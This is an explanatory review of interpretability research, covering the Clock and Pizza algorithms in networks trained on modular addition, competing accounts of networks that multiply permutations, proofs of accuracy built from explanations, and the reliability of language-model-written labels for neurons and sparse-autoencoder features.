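cos(wa + wb) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb
sin(wa + wb) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

Take 8 + 6. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°, the position of 2. The network then scores each candidate by its closeness to that point:

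Clock logit for c = cos(w(a + b − c))

The logit is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and lower for everything else.

These identities multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the values it copies by weights that also depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues tested what a network would learn without this ability. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer, Model B, with Model A, whose attention weights they fixed at a constant so that attention could only add the two embeddings.

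### The Pizza

Model A also learned circles, but its outputs didn't match the Clock. Zhong and colleagues proposed that it uses the point halfway between the two embeddings:

midpoint = ((cos wa + cos wb) / 2, (sin wa + sin wb) / 2)
= cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second line shows that the midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or in the opposite direction if the first cosine is negative. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The regions around these lines divide the disc like slices of pizza.

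For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. The pair 1 and 1, which also adds up to 2, has its midpoint on the opposite side, at 30°. Doubling either angle and ignoring full turns gives 60°, the position of 2.

The network can double an angle without multiplying a by b, because absolute values are nearly enough:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Using this formula once gives the first coordinate of the doubled angle, and using it again with t reduced by 45° gives the second. Pairs of neurons can easily produce absolute values, since each neuron outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. For 8 and 6, this approximation gives a point at about 63°, still closest to the 60° of the answer 2. In one trained network that Zhong and colleagues took apart, 44 neurons served a single circle and approximated the doubling closely. The resulting logits are

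Pizza logit for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 8 and 6, this distance is 0.87, so the answer 2 gets a logit of 0.87 and its neighbours get 0.75.

The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 is at 30° and 7 is at 210°, so their midpoint is the centre, the first factor is zero and every candidate gets a logit of zero. The pair 2 and 8 has the same midpoint but a different sum, 10 instead of 8. The Clock gets the right answer for 1 and 7 because it adds the angles, and 30° + 210° = 240°, the position of 8.

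With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still have weak logits. Using several circles with different frequencies reduces the problem, because two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Model A answered 32.8% of questions correctly when the researchers kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept the first three. Model B needed only three circles to answer every question correctly. Model A also had three circles on which every angle was doubled, and with all six it made no mistakes. In the 12-hour example, doubling moves both 1 and 7 to 60°, and the point opposite that is 240°, the position of the right answer, 8.

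### Sorting networks into the two classes

Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics for deciding which algorithm a network uses. The first asks how a logit would respond to tiny changes in the embedding of a, and how it would respond to the same changes in the embedding of b:

gradient symmetricity = average cosine similarity between the two sets of responses

A network that uses only the sum of the embeddings responds identically to both and scores 1, or 100%. The Clock multiplies the embeddings, so its responses generally differ. The second metric concerns the logit of the right answer:

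distance irrelevance = average spread among questions with the same a − b / spread among all questions

The spread is the standard deviation. In a Pizza network, the logit depends on a − b, so questions with the same difference have similar logits and the ratio is low.

| | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

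The researchers also tested how well each formula fit Model A's logits. When they isolated each of the model's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained just over 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The researchers rejected the Clock explanation for this model, but 75% is a high score, and someone who had only thought of the Clock might have been satisfied with it.

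Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with a mixture of the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × ordinary attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

As α increased, the networks changed fairly abruptly from Pizzas to Clocks, and wider networks changed at higher values of α. But the type of attention alone doesn't determine whether a network is a Pizza or a Clock. After several attempts, the researchers trained a very wide network with fully ordinary attention that was a Pizza by both metrics.

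The two classes also leave out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings close enough to circles to qualify, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest answered just as accurately with embeddings arranged in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

### What the neurons do in a Pizza

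Zhong and colleagues mostly checked the doubling of angles by running the neurons on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the neurons do it. They trained networks with constant attention and 512 neurons, and found that most neurons respond mainly to one frequency. Each neuron also has a phase φ, which sets the direction in the disc where its activation is highest. Its output weights have a phase almost exactly twice as large. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, the neurons of one frequency together contribute

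sum over neurons of max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so this sum approximates an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. The integral is exactly ⅔ × cos(w(a + b − c)), the pattern needed to pick the right answer. In the most closely studied network, the sum differed from the integral by only 3–5%.

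The same network had constant attention, so it should have been a Pizza, but the Clock formula fitted its logits better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker signal in each neuron at twice its main frequency. At that frequency opposite numbers coincide, as 1 and 7 did above, so the extra signal raises the right answer's logit where the Pizza method raises it least. When the researchers kept only the part of the logits that came from absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.85 for the Clock formula.

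A network can therefore compute its answer like a Pizza and have logits like a Clock. Distance irrelevance depends only on the logits, which undermines it as a test of the algorithm. The integral explanation also has limits. Among 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had the same main frequency at the input and output of every neuron. In 78 of those, or about half of all the networks, the doubling of phases held well at all the main frequencies.

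### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that Clocks and Pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. Suppose an answer modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the answer must be 10, the only number on both lists.

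The researchers fitted waves to the totals that neurons compute before negative values become zero. They did this in transformers with constant and with ordinary attention, and in plain networks without attention, with up to four layers. Nearly every neuron in the first layer had the form

total ≈ cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

where s and t are fixed shifts. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, such a wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron can't tell 1, 7 and 13 apart. These numbers belong to the same coset, here a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. With a modulus of 67 the wave repeats after slightly more than six numbers, so 1, 7 and 13 produce similar but unequal values. McCracken and colleagues call a set of this kind an approximate coset. Each frequency points to an approximate coset that contains the answer, and several frequencies together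 single it out.

They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found this growth in all three types of network. They could also replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy across a wide range of training settings. The fit needed additional waves that depend on a + b in deeper layers of the transformers.

There is strong evidence that the networks combine a few waves, but weaker evidence for calling this an "approximate Chinese remainder theorem". The researchers had first expected networks to follow the exact theorem. They found that networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, along with others that didn't, so they broadened the idea of a coset to include both. As they acknowledge in their proof, any neuron shaped like a wave meets the broader definition, so the name adds little to the finding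 about waves. The name has more specific support from tests with a modulus of 66, where all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

None of this contradicts the distinction between Clocks and Pizzas. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a graph-search method that programmers can implement in several ways, and they acknowledge that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the waves very differently. Their account and that of Zhong and colleagues mainly describe the networks at different levels.

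In December 2025, several of the same researchers argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. In Zhong and colleagues' account of the Clock, attention adds the angles before the neurons receive their input, so the neurons should receive points on a circle. To test this, the researchers took all first-layer neurons with the same main frequency, recorded their totals for all 3,481 questions and looked for the directions in which these totals varied most.

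They applied this to one Pizza and one Clock that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, the shape predicted for a Pizza. A plain network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together had a different shape, a torus, which is the surface of a doughnut. It needed four directions, because it keeps the two angles separate:

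disc: (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)
torus: (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb)

The researchers proved that the shape depends on the neurons' shifts. If every neuron has the same shift for a as for b, the shape is a disc, and if the two shifts vary independently, it is a torus. Neurons of this form can't produce the Clock's circle. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the two shifts were usually close to equal, whether attention was ordinary or constant. The researchers also recalculated the two older metrics using every combination of a, b and c. Zhong and colleagues had measured gradient symmetricity on a random sample of 100 combinations. The scores for the two kinds of transformer overlapped, so neither metric could always be used to distinguish them.

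The disc in the published Clock is a serious problem for the original account, since this was one of the networks the account was supposed to explain. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go too far in describing the two kinds of transformer as very close under every metric, because their own comparison shows a large difference in gradient symmetricity. A network that used only the sum of the embeddings would score 100% on this metric, and Zhong and colleagues' Clock scored 33%, so it must do more than use the sum. One possible explanation is Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' finding that, with ordinary attention, a few neurons respond partly to the sum of the angles, as a Clock's neurons should.

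The disagreement also depends on what counts as a Clock. Zhong and colleagues place the multiplication in the attention layer, while Yip and colleagues describe the Clock as multiplying in the neurons. A disc at the neurons' input is evidence against the first version but is compatible with the second. The disagreement is therefore partly a real one about what one layer contains and partly a result of defining "Clock" imprecisely. It matters for the proposal in *Zoom In* that similar circuits form in different networks, because Clocks and Pizzas had looked like a clear counterexample.

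### Two stories about networks that multiply permutations

A similar dispute arose over permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects, such as shuffles of a few cards. Performing one shuffle after another is equivalent to a single shuffle, called their product. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, so a network trained to find products faces 14,400 questions. The networks in this dispute had one layer of neurons:

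logit for z = bias + sum over neurons of output weight for z × max(0, left weight for x + right weight for y)

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that these networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. The simplest useful one assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, and larger matrices capture more detail. In their explanation, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them in its neurons and compares the result with the matrix of each candidate z. Chughtai and colleagues found that each neuron's weights were combinations of the entries of one representation, and that the logits correlated with the result of this comparison.

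*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. A coset here is a set of shuffles, such as all those that move the card in position 5 to position 1. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron tests whether the combined shuffle belongs to this set.

The shuffle performed first moves the card from position 5 to some position m, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's total as m goes from 1 to 5. The other shuffle moves a card from some position j to position 1, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as j goes from 1 to 5. If j equals m, the contributions cancel and the card from position 5 ends up in position 1. If they differ, the total is positive in half the cases and negative in the other half. The neuron outputs zero for negative totals too, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect those.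 Tests for every combination of starting and finishing position identify the shuffle completely.

To look for such neurons, Stander and colleagues measured how much a neuron's left or right contribution varies within cosets:

coset concentration = sum of the variances within each coset / total variance

Researchers tried all 156 possible families of cosets for permutations of five cards and kept the best match for each neuron. Picking the best of so many makes a low score easier to get, but most scores were below one in a million, far too low for this selection to explain. In the median network, they could remove the 24 worst-matching neurons out of 128 without losing any accuracy.

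In a further test on 128 networks, reversing the signs of both contributions left accuracy at 100%, as the cancellation story predicts, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing each neuron's output with the absolute value of its total reduced the loss, since a neuron could then respond to negative totals as well.

Stander and colleagues found no sign that the neurons multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrices are just 1 and −1. They also showed that the earlier evidence for matrix multiplication was compatible with both explanations. Any quantity that is constant on cosets concentrates on certain representations, and the logits can correlate with a comparison of matrices because they reflect the number of cosets two shuffles share.

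### What the two stories left out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that both groups had described real properties of individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. Their own explanation uses a "rho-set", a set of vectors that each matrix of a representation only reorders. For example, from a network trained on shuffles of four cards, they extracted four vectors that point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Each shuffle has a matrix that turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. For five cards, the main example is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

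If R(x) is the matrix for shuffle x, and b and b′ are members of the set, a neuron's weights are, up to scaling,

left weight for x = b · R(x)a
right weight for y = −a · R(y)b′
output weight for z = −b · R(z)b′

The vector a is the same for all the neurons in a circuit, and every pair of b and b′ has at least one neuron. Adding up the neurons gives

logit for z = −(sum over all pairs of [b · R(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × max(0, a · (b − b′)))

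where x⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes x. For the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the shuffle that changes nothing, so the term in square brackets is simply b · b′. This is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, which would lower the logit most, but in those cases the last factor is zero. The right answer therefore escapes the largest penalties. For some representations, Wu and colleagues proved that it always gets the highest logit.

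They also proved that a neuron's left or right weights have this form exactly when they satisfy both earlier descriptions, that is, when the weights come from a single representation and are constant on cosets. For single neurons, then, the two earlier descriptions combine into this one. Wu and colleagues add how a neuron's input weights relate to its output weights, and how neurons relate to one another.

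The addition also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' data learned one representation with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest rho-set has 5 members for the first and 10 for the second, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Among the remaining representations, networks also more often learned those with a smaller minimum rho-set.

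### Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with a compact proof, a method that Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The idea is that a good explanation of a network should make it possible to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every question. A program called a verifier does this in four steps:

1. It takes the trained weights and the explanation, which labels each neuron with a representation and a rho-set, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
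2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of a wrong one. The formula above depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the margin is the same for every question and one run is enough.
3. It uses the weights to calculate a limit on how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the questions for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

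For example, if the margin is 5 and the logits can shift by at most 3 relative to one another, the right answer must still have the highest logit. If they could shift by 6, the verifier can't guarantee anything for that question. A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but never makes it false, because the verifier measures the gap between the idealised network and the real one.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. They compared this verifier with one based on cosets and with brute force, which runs the network on every question.

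| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Rho-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

Few networks had a guarantee near the average of 50.4%. The rho-set verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron, and others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. These networks still satisfied both earlier descriptions, so only the attempt at a proof revealed that their mechanism was different.

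The coset verifier's 0% is weaker evidence against the coset story than it seems. To translate that informal story into a verifier, Wu and colleagues assumed the worst case wherever it leaves the weights unspecified, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They also obtained no useful guarantee from the representation story, which doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication. A good guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation captures enough of a network to account for its accuracy, but another explanation might do as well. Many different circuits fit even tiny networks that compute the logical function XOR.

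Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset story could not explain, and the effects were in the same direction as before. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset story, although different results could have refuted it.

Yip and colleagues used the same approach to test their integral explanation of the Pizza. In their main network, they could guarantee that the neurons' sum was within 48–70% of the integral, depending on the frequency, without running the network on every input. A cruder calculation that ignored the positions of the rectangles gave a limit of about 85%. The improvement is modest, since the actual error was only 3–5%. They attribute the gap between the guaranteed and actual error to errors in neighbouring parts of the curve partly cancelling out, which they did not yet understand.

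## Labels written by language models for neurons and features

Researchers could study the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, but a sparse autoencoder may have millions of features, so they usually have a language model write the labels. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces this approach to 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

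### How the procedure works

The details vary, but there are usually four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the activation of a neuron or feature on every token.
2. Collect the passages on which the activation is highest.
3. Ask a second language model what these passages have in common. Its answer, usually a short phrase, becomes the label.
4. Score the label by how well a language model can use it to predict the component's activations.

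Researchers score labels in several ways. In simulation, the scoring model uses the label to estimate the component's activation on each token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the true activations. In detection, the model uses the label to predict which passages contain a token that activates the component. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label. In generation, it writes new passages from the label alone, and researchers count how many of them strongly activate the component.

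A common score for detection and fuzzing is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating examples accepted + share of non-activating examples rejected)

Guessing scores 0.5 on average. On the simulation test, only about 1,000 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, or 0.3%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf add that even a high score is hard to interpret, because it may partly reflect how well the scoring model recognises patterns.

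### A label that was too broad

Neuronpedia, a website that stores features and their labels, described one feature of the language model Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions that use "n't". *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked this label with a system that proposes several labels for a feature, writes texts to test each one and revises the labels based on the results.

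| Contraction in the test text | Expected from the label | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| can't | Active | Active |
| won't | Active | Zero |
| don't | Active | Zero |

The feature responds to the ending of "can't", so the system narrowed the label accordingly.

The original label could still have scored well. Suppose the test uses 20 activating passages, all containing "can't", and 20 random passages, one of which happens to contain "don't". A scoring model that applies the label correctly accepts all of the first group and rejects 19 of the second, for a balanced accuracy of 0.975. If every passage in the second group contained "won't" or "don't", the score would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

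Labels can also be too narrow. If a feature responds to two unrelated patterns and the label mentions only one, the scoring model might miss half of the activating passages but reject all the non-activating ones, and the label would still score 0.75. If the test uses only the strongest activations, and these all show the pattern in the label, the score could be 1.

A label can fit a feature's strong activations better than its weak ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One well-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occur on other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers asked another Claude model to rate, from 0 to 3, how well the label fitted about 1,000 passages that activated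 the feature. The ratings were high for strong activations and fell for weak ones.

These ratings measure only how often the bridge is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it much harder to quantify how often the feature is active when the bridge is present, because that requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature activated strongly each time.

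Generation tests can reveal labels that are too broad. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, Han and colleagues found that activations simulated from Neuronpedia's labels had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true ones, but only 9% of the sentences written from those labels activated the right feature. With their own labels, the correlation rose only to 0.67, but the share of sentences that succeeded rose to 28%. They tested just ten features per layer. The test is also demanding, since a sentence counted as a success only if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest original example.

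*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for labels roughly as follows. The evidence is weak if only selected activating examples support the label. It is moderate if the label predicts activations on unseen passages, both activating and non-activating, and stronger if the label also predicts them correctly on near misses such as "won't". The survey treats the feature's role in the model and its usefulness for practical tasks as separate claims.

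### Early tests on neurons

Researchers knew before GPT-4 that top-activating examples could be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the apparent meaning of directions in BERT changed with the dataset. They noticed the problem when they read the sentences that most activated a neuron in the model's last layer.

The researchers attribute this partly to the narrowness of text collections, which contain only a small part of the English sentences people could write. Suppose a neuron responds to a complicated mixture of properties. The sentences that activate it most might all be about sport in a collection of news reports, and might all contain dates in an encyclopedia. The labels "sport" and "dates" would each fit their examples without describing the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues also point to the geometry of BERT's activation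 space, where a direction may correspond to a concept only among similar sentences or only within one dataset. They recommend testing every label on several datasets.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They read each label as claiming that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. They also read it as claiming that intervening on the neuron changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the expected causal effect.

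"All and no others" is a strict standard that few short phrases could meet for any component. The lack of causal effect is more damaging, although a concept spread over many neurons would produce the same result. Huang and colleagues question whether neurons are the right unit to label and whether ordinary language is precise enough for the labels.

Sparse autoencoders were partly an answer to the first doubt, and there is good evidence that their features are easier to label than neurons. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random features and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet and predict their activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. The researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Most of the features were not simply copies of neurons, since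 for 82% of those sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had activations that correlated with the feature's above 0.3.

### Better explainers

The language models that write labels have also improved. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to write labels. They insert a feature's direction into the model's own activations and ask it to describe the feature. The model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then proposes several labels for each new feature, and another model writes texts based on each label. Further training favours the label whose texts activate the feature most over a plausible label whose texts activate it less.

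The table gives the percentage of generated texts that activated the right feature. Each range covers two layers.

| Source of the labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Neuronpedia's default | 28–34% | 16–38% |
| GPT-5 | 47–54% | 19–35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50–56% | 19–44% |
| SAEExplainer | 52–58% | 27–54% |

For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's label mentioned coding syntax related to web development, and a text written from that label produced an activation of zero. The new label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from it produced an activation of 136. The highest value Neuronpedia had stored for the feature was 81.

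SAEExplainer's advantage on this test is partly expected, because its training rewarded success on nearly the same test. That doesn't explain the gains from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude, which in Llama 3.1 8B are much larger than SAEExplainer's further improvement. Even the best labels in the table fail for more than two in five texts. He and colleagues also found that their labels were less likely to give similar descriptions to features with very different directions, which matters if researchers use the labels to sort features into classes.

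### High scores without reading the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) found that some standard tests contain clues to the right answers. Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small use passages of 17 tokens, cut so that the strongest activation usually falls on the ninth. The ninth token is therefore almost always marked in activating passages and almost never in non-activating ones.

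Chen compared the language models that had scored the labels with a rule that accepts a passage whenever its ninth token is marked. On 1,001 stored runs for 500 random features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the label or the words of the passage, compared with 0.838 for the language models. A second rule, which only counted the marks, scored 0.969 because non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

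Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks on non-activating passages had been in random places, the first rule would have scored 0.880 and its advantage would no longer have been clear. The second rule doesn't depend on where those marks were.

The original simulation test on GPT-2 XL has a similar weakness. OpenAI's files contain the passages that activate each neuron most, along with random ones, and list the five strongest first. Predicting activity throughout those five passages gave an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations based on the labels. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it can't have used it, but the comparison shows that its score is weak evidence of the labels' quality.

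It is less clear whether the clues affected the conclusions people drew from the scores. Only 16 fuzzing passages per scoring model had a clue that pointed to the wrong answer, and the models usually answered those correctly. Chen also scored 49 features with Jev, a commercial model, using passages cut at random positions to remove the clue. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 after Chen shuffled the labels among the features, so the labels contained useful information.

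Jev's average was higher on Neuronpedia's own passages, at 0.478, but the two sets of scores ranked the features fairly similarly (rank correlation 0.732). Chen therefore found no proof that the clue changes which features look best, though 49 features is a small sample. The absolute scores are less trustworthy, and Chen recommends publishing them beside the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

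### Plausible features in random networks

Even when a label passes a fair test, that doesn't show that training produced the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. A third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model on fresh random noise in place of the embeddings, so that no token had a consistent representation.

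Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while scores for the control were close to chance. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models.

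The labels for random networks needn't be wrong. A network with fixed random weights still turns the same token into much the same activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that token, and a language model can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random weights preserve superposition. If the input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, it can be written as x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z says how much of each is present. Multiplying by random weights W gives

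Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum of the same few items in new directions. An autoencoder could then find structure that comes from the text and not from anything the network learned.

One measure did separate the two kinds of network. For each feature, the researchers calculated how its activation is spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(sum over tokens of p × log p)

where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a token. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests increasingly abstract features. In random models it generally stayed lower and didn't rise in this way.

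Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models. Earlier researchers found that trained networks did much better than random ones in chess, where useful concepts may correspond less neatly to individual inputs. An average label score doesn't distinguish a feature that responds to one word from a feature that took the whole network to compute.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

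If an autoencoder found the features a model really uses, training it again should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so the researchers paired the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this twice, once using the directions an autoencoder uses to detect features and once using the directions it uses to rebuild activations. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

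Dictionaries of about 32,000 features from Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while dictionaries of about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries from Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the missing features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in detection, yet its cosine similarity to its partner in the second dictionary was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for the contrast. Shared features had better labels on average, but many unshared features also had high scores. Anyone who counts the features in a class using only one autoencoder will therefore miss members that another run would have found.

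Overlap depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mainly used one that keeps a fixed number of features active at a time. Autoencoders of an older type, which penalises total activation, shared more features, and earlier researchers had reported over 90% overlap for small dictionaries from GPT-2. Larger dictionaries had less overlap, so increasing their size did not bring them closer to one definitive list.

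*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) made this result look less worrying. It estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run, across several models and types of autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

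They also found that unstable features reflect groups of directions that do recur. For example, a model might represent some property on a plane in its activation space. One autoencoder might describe the plane with one pair of directions, and another might use a pair rotated from the first. Few of the individual features would match, although both dictionaries cover the same plane. The stable unit to classify would then be the plane. Researchers sometimes group related features by hand, but usually because their labels are similar rather than because the group recurs.

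### "Reasoning" features

A label such as "reasoning" is much harder to check than one such as "can't", which only requires looking for the word in the text. Galichin and colleagues, in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), listed words associated with reasoning and looked for features that activate selectively on them. Other researchers identified features by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text, and found that steering these features can make a model's reasoning longer and more confident.

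*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a feature could pick out reasoning texts by responding to words that are common in them, such as "wait", "but" and "let". Steering that feature might make the model write "wait" more often and so continue for longer, even if the feature doesn't represent any step of the reasoning.

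They began by ranking the features of several models by how well they separated reasoning from ordinary web text:

d = (average activation on reasoning − average activation on ordinary text) / standard deviation

For each text they used the feature's highest activation, and for each combination of model, layer and dataset they kept the top 100 features. They then took a few of the words or short phrases that activated a feature most, inserted them into ordinary text, and calculated d again between the altered text and the original. They called an effect large if d was at least 0.8, medium if it was at least 0.5, and small if it was at least 0.2.

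The table shows some of the results for features selected on mathematics problems.

| Model and layer | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 17 | 54 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

Across all 22 combinations, 45% to 90% of the features responded to the inserted words. This range is a high estimate because it includes small effects and uses each feature's strongest result from several ways of inserting words. In the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects, which is still enough to make the label "reasoning" unreliable without further tests.

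For 248 features that had not responded to inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected and looked for two kinds of counterexample. It wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and it reworded the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most, without changing their meaning. A text without reasoning counted if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages, and a reworded passage counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. The search could run for up to ten rounds. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook explanations.

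The zero result is less informative than the first experiment. A determined search would probably find exceptions to most labels, including useful ones. Gemini also made the final judgement. The definition requires a single feature to respond to reasoning in any wording and to nothing else. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model could spread reasoning over many features, or combine it with cue words in one feature.

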